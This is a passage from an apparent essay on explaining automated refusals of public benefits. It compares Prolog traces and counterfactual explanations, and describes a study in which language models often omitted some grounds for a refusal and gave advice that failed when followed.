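A short program could catch some of the errors by comparing the trace with the Prolog terms that the prompt makes GPT-4 quote. In the Polish case, it would have found that the line making the document essential was missing. It could also flag any sentence that quotes no term, such as the one about the extra right. It would miss a wrong sentence that quotes a correct term. *Explanation as a process* (2021) avoids the problem by wording its explanations with fixed templates instead of a language model. Users open a Prolog tree one step at a time.

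### Two answers to "why was I refused?"

Newer models should drop fewer steps than GPT-4 did. But even a perfect rewriting of a trace can give people useless advice, because the trace may contain only one of several grounds, as Nadia's does. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including American rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family has assets over $100,000 and also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars them from public housing. Gemma-4-12B cited the correct regulation but mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

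Arunkumar V gives an exact test of whether changing the facts in an explanation can reverse a refusal. A ground is a set of facts that together guarantee the refusal, but no longer do if any one is removed. To pass the test, the explanation must include at least one fact from every ground. If two grounds share no facts, changing the facts in just one of them can't reverse the refusal. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of refusals with several grounds couldn't be reversed by changing the facts in any single ground. The count gives equal weight to every possible combination of facts, so it doesn't measure how often this happens to real applicants.

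The strongest models passed the test in 92% to 99% of the refusals sampled for having several grounds, but averaged only 84% when there were four or more. Whether an explanation cited a true ground barely predicted whether it passed. Language models asked to judge correctness also missed the problem, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least four points out of five. The criteria that Billi and colleagues used would not detect it either, because a rewritten trace can be correct, readable and complete, and an applicant who follows it can still be refused again.

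A counterfactual that leads to an award has to address every ground for refusal, as Nadia's did by giving both the residence date and the income limit. Calculating it with the program is safer than asking a language model for it. Arunkumar V told three small models to state exactly what the person should change. Their advice, followed exactly, worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. Even when the models were given the smallest sufficient change and only had to explain it, the advice worked in 30% to 69% of cases. Larger models might do better, but the logic program already produces the right answer before a language model rewrites it.

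For contesting a decision, the trace is often more useful, because a counterfactual assumes the rules are correct. A program could truthfully tell Mia that she would owe nothing if her employer had reported no income, but that would not lead her to the division by 26. Karim's counterfactual would say that he would have received the allowance if he had moved to the town by 1 October 2025. He knows that he did, so he would realise that something was wrong, but the trace also gives him the false date to look for in his file. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes the related point that readers of counterfactual examples have to infer the rule themselves. The 2017 proposal that made counterfactuals popular in machine learning claimed that they would also help people contest decisions, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines that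 claim.

Arunkumar V used language models as simulated readers, so the comparison still needs testing on people. A department could randomly assign refused applicants to receive its ordinary letter, a trace, a counterfactual, or both a trace and a counterfactual. Officials could later recheck every refusal and correct the remaining mistakes. The department could then count how many wrongly refused people had won a correction themselves, and how many correctly refused people had spent months on a hopeless appeal. Suppose 30% of the wrongly refused succeeded with the ordinary letter and 40% with a trace. The department would need about 360 wrongly refused people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.
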